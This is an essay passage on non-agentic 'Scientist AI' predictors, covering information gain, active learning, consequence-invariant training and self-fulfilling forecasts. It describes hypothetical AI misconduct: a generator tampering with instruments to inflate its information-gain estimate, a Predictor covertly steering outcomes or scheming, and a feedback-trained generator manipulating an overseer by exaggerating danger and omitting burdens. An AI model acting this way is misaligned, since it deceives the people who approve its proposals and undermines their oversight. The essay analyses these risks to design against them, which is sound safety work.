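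1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Draw a relevant theory from the posterior, so that more probable theories come up more often.
3. Draw a result that the experiment might have if that theory were true.

The machine then calculates

log₂ [P(result | theory) / P(result)],

and the network learns to predict the average. Suppose a town's health officer thinks that the well and the grain are equally likely to have made her patients ill. A test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if it was the well and 0.1 if it was the grain, so a positive result has a probability of 0.5 overall. If the machine draws the well and a positive result, the value is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If it draws the well and a negative result, the value is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. The grain gives the same two values with the results reversed. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 ×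 2.32, or 0.53 bits, which is the test's expected information gain. A test on which the theories agree would score 0 every time.

The machine can do all this without running an experiment, because the calculation uses only probabilities that a predictor can supply.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information gain. The network that estimates this gain will make mistakes, and the generator that proposes experiments might learn to exploit them. For example, it might propose that staff reprogram the laboratory's instruments in a way whose information gain the network greatly overestimates. The paper suggests excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the machine's own computations as outside the world that the experiment is about. Another copy of Scientist AI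 would block proposals that seemed dangerous or unethical.

The generator needs these precautions because it favours some outcomes over others. It has a goal about a question, but can pursue that goal only by making suggestions.

### A machine that leaves questions open

LawZero's 2026 essay describes a more passive machine, which averages over rival theories instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. Fornasiere and colleagues add that its users cannot give it a drive to look for one. A generator still suggests hypotheses and raises questions, but it need not be neutral, because a separate estimator evaluates its output.

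In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into a "scaffold", ordinary code that people can read and audit. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations and query the Predictor, the part of the system that gives probabilities. They accept that the whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not.

These accounts differ less than they seem to, because even a machine with no interest in experiments can answer questions about them. The officer can ask it how likely each test would be to come out positive if the well is the source, and if it is not. She can then work out on paper what she would gain from each test and order the best one. In his 2025 talk, Bengio similarly compared the machine to a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments, but added that people could later use it to plan them. The essay is right that users cannot give the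 estimator a drive to find things out, but they can supply that drive themselves.

### What passivity costs

Learning can be extremely slow if nobody chooses the experiments. Suppose the officer wants to know how much chlorine makes a barrel of well water safe. Every dose above some threshold kills the bacterium and no dose below it does, but she knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 1 gram. She tries half a gram. If that works, she tries a quarter, and if it fails, she tries three quarters. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow the range to less than a thousandth of a gram.

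Suppose she has to learn from whatever doses other people happened to try, spread at random over the range. She would need on the order of 1,000 results. Even then, the gap between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked would be about two thousandths of a gram on average. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones, to get the error down to ε. For an error of one part in a million, that is about 20 chosen examples instead of about a million random ones.

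*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out that a learner who can choose its questions never needs more answers than one who can't, since it can always take the examples in the order they come. But the benefit of choosing depends on the problem. If high doses were poisonous, and only a narrow band were both effective and safe, the officer could not start halving until she had found one dose inside the band. For a problem like this, the method in *Activized Learning* (2011) uses half its questions on examples in the order they arrive, and gives up if none of them is positive.

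Bisection is a fixed rule for testing the middle of whatever range remains. A clockwork device could follow it, and would work the same way whatever quantity it was searching for. So someone can get the large advantage of chosen questions without a machine that wants to know the answer.

The rule is this simple only because someone has already worked out that halving is best for thresholds. Where nobody knows such a rule, a system has to compare possible experiments by what each would probably reveal. That is closer to pursuing a goal, but the system can still be doing a calculation someone else asked for and stop once it has produced a list.

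### Training that ignores consequences

A machine could also pick up a goal that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by making training consequence-invariant, which means that training must not reward or select a Predictor for the effects its predictions would have if people used them. Training may penalise it for forecasting harm inaccurately, but not for causing harm. Developers also must not keep a version because it was the most accurate after release, since it might have scored well by making events easier to predict. They can still add what they observe after a release to the data for a later training run.

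Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance that it goes up is whatever probability the Predictor announces, provided that this is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, so a Predictor that secretly favoured 10 could steer the number there by announcing 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

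Consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes up from down, so a Predictor with no preference should treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways:

P(up at z) = 1 − P(up at −z).

To satisfy the rule, a Predictor that announces 0.75 at 5 must announce 0.25 at −5. The Predictor that favours 10 breaks the rule because it would announce 0.75 at both. But the protection is incomplete. A Predictor that steered the number back to 0 from both sides would satisfy the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is hard to check from a machine's answers. They don't expect a half-trained Predictor to have it, since its random errors will be lopsided. They require only that the training process not favour one Predictor over its mirror image.

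They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a scheming Predictor by accident. Bengio's talk compares this to playing the board game Go at random. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a Predictor with a secret plan would have to bias many answers in a coordinated way, and very few possible Predictors do that.

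Rarity cannot be the whole argument, because accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among all the possible ones, and training is supposed to find them. The important difference is that the training signal leads towards accuracy but not towards a coordinated plot. The July paper expresses this as a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but they have not proved this for any particular danger. If plotting happened to correlate with a feature that training rewards, C could be large.

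### Predictions that alter what they predict

Even a Predictor with no goals affects events, because people act on its predictions. If it predicts that the well will probably make people ill next week, they will stay away from it and fewer will fall ill. In the garden of imps, Emily's beliefs changed what the children did in much the same way.

We could ask for a prediction that will still be right after people have heard it. This means finding a probability q such that

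q = P(event | the machine answers q).

When a prediction affects its own outcome, several values may each come true if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that investors will also see the answer. An answer of 0.1 would be correct because it would keep investors away, and 0.9 would be correct because it would lead them to invest. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but only precariously. Accuracy does not determine which of these the oracle should give, so a preference about the company could decide it.

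*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking how likely the event would be if the answer had no effect on the world. Heitzig objects that the founder will read the answer, so the estimate would describe a world she isn't in. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking among the self-fulfilling answers without regard to their consequences, for instance by taking the one that is least definite about the future. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose, and it may pick the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. This reintroduces a preference about the world, but one that people have written down where others can inspect it.

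Heitzig would take away the choice by having the oracle report a range. The range must be as small as possible while still being right whichever part of it the founder relies on. Suppose her chance of success would be 0.3 if the oracle said nothing. If it announced 0.3, a few investors would lose heart and her chance would fall a little. Announcing each new figure would lower her chance again, until it reached 0.1. The oracle would then report "0.1 to 0.3". This leaves out 0.9, which would also have come true, so Heitzig offers a variant that covers every self-fulfilling value. The oracle would then report "0.1 to 0.9", a range so wide that it hardly helps the founder. Somebody still has to choose between these rules, but they can do so before anyone has asked about a particular company.

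This problem affects some experiments more than others. A forecast about a jar of well water has no effect on the water, but a forecast of how many households will stop using the well when ordered to may well affect how many do.

### Where a goal can enter

There are five places where a goal can enter an inquiry that uses a predictor.

- **The main question.** A predictor can estimate the source of an illness as readily as the strain of the bacterium. Someone has to ask about one of them, and the officer asks about the source because she wants to protect people.
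- **The auxiliary questions.** Once the main question and the standard for judging answers are fixed, a rule such as bisection or a calculation of expected gain can often select these. A goal enters here only if the selector has some other reason for its choice, such as keeping the laboratory busy.
- **The score.** Different measures of accuracy can rank the same two tests differently, as can different practical stakes. A designer who chooses information gain has already decided what kind of improvement counts.
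- **Execution.** Running an experiment can harm people or use up money, and a measure of information does not include these costs unless someone puts them in.
- **Feedback.** If the results of earlier proposals train the system that makes the next ones, training selects for whatever brought those results about.

In the first four places, people can write the goal down and argue about it. Feedback is more dangerous because it can create a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose the town rewarded its experiment generator whenever an experiment actually reduced the officer's uncertainty. Experiments reduce uncertainty only if she runs them, so the generator would learn to make proposals she found hard to refuse. It might exaggerate the danger of the well, or leave out how the experiment would burden the households that use it. The 2025 design avoids this by training the generator on estimates the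 machine derives from its own theories, so her decision doesn't affect its reward.

### Whether it matters what the outputs are called

Critics reply that the distinction Fornasiere and colleagues draw between a chess program and a neutral classifier is only a difference in name. A program could label every legal chess move with its chance of leading to a win, and its makers could call the labels classifications. Someone who always plays the move with the highest label would then have a chess player without changing the program.

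The critics are right that the name makes no difference, but the two kinds of program differ in whether their outputs depend on how they are used. Suppose the person starts playing the move with the lowest label. A program that only estimates chances will give the same labels as before, and the person will lose. A program with the goal of winning would reverse its labels. The same test applies to a machine that ranks experiments. If the town announced that it would run only the lowest-ranked experiment, a machine that estimated information gain would keep its ranking, but one with the goal of getting the information would put the best experiment last.

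The critics have a better case about the system as a whole. The labels and the person who follows them together make a chess player, and someone built the goal, "leading to a win," into the labels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its own outputs and each new observation back into its next question. Scientist AI's research cycle is similar. The machine proposes an experiment, someone carries it out, and the result affects the next proposal. The cycle falls short of an agent's loop mainly because people decide each time whether to go ahead. If the officer approved every proposal without reading it, the town would in effect have an agent that seeks information, even if its Predictor had no goals.

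### Whether science needs an active seeker

Critics also argue that science works best when investigators seek out evidence, so a passive machine will always lag behind them. The threshold example and the difficulty of learning causes from records both support this argument. If people who use a well are ill more often, the well may be making them ill, or they may be poor and ill for some other reason. Closing the well could show which explanation is right, even if no amount of observation would.

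A Predictor's data can include other people's experiments. If another town once closed a similar well, the Predictor can learn from what happened there. But if nobody has ever run the experiment that would decide between two theories, it can only keep averaging over them. The critics are therefore right that some inquiries need action. But the part of the system that weighs the evidence need not take the action or want it taken, because the officer can close the well herself and give the Predictor the result.

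This is slow, and a rival with an agent that designs, runs and learns from its own experiments might overtake her. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can gather information automatically. They allow one of its parts to learn which searches or simulations to run, as long as it is rewarded for bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior that its existing data support. This rewards better use of old evidence, but not the search for a decisive new experiment. People would have to write a rule for that into the scaffold or ask for the experiment themselves. A rule to collect as much information as possible from the world would bring back the dangers of knowledge-seeking agents, although the rule would at least be visible. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such agents to later work and say that their safety argument no longer applies if developers train the Predictor itself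 on live feedback.

Defenders of disinterested predictors can answer the claim that such a predictor is useless for research, but not yet the claim that it would lose a race. How far behind it would fall depends on how often the results are needed and how long people take to approve each step. An officer who runs one experiment a week would lose little time by reading the proposals first, but a laboratory that runs thousands a day could not have a person read them all.

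### Who asked the questions in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were answering difficult questions on a large scale. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a run in which an OpenAI system generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. In another run, an OpenAI system searched the Linux kernel on its own, found nearly a thousand flaws that would let users gain privileges they should not have, confirmed them and drafted fixes.

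In the search for flaws, the main question was where Linux's security fails. That question matters because people depend on Linux, whether or not the system cares about them. Nobody could have given the system a complete list of auxiliary questions in advance, because which code to test next depends on what the last test revealed. The system had to set those questions itself, and it could do so without first deciding that security was worth the effort. Similarly, a system that receives a conjecture to prove has to find its own lemmas. Neither system is a predictor in the sense used here, so their success does not show that a disinterested predictor could have done the same. Mathematics is also an unusually safe subject in which to let a system choose its own auxiliary questions, because trying out a lemma does not harm anyone.

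*From AGI to ASI* describes a possible future in which almost anyone could launch runs like these for a few dollars. Deciding which problems to submit and which results to read would then be a larger part of the work.

It can be hard to tell from a result who asked which question. AI agents also run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. If such a tournament selected a drug for the officer's patients, she could test it without knowing whether the agents had arrived at it on their own or a researcher had steered them towards it.

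In the first case, people would have supplied only the main question, and in the second, they would have supplied some of the auxiliary questions too. A full record of the prompts and the searches that followed could settle how much of the inquiry was the machines' own, but testing the drug could not, because it would work equally well in either case.
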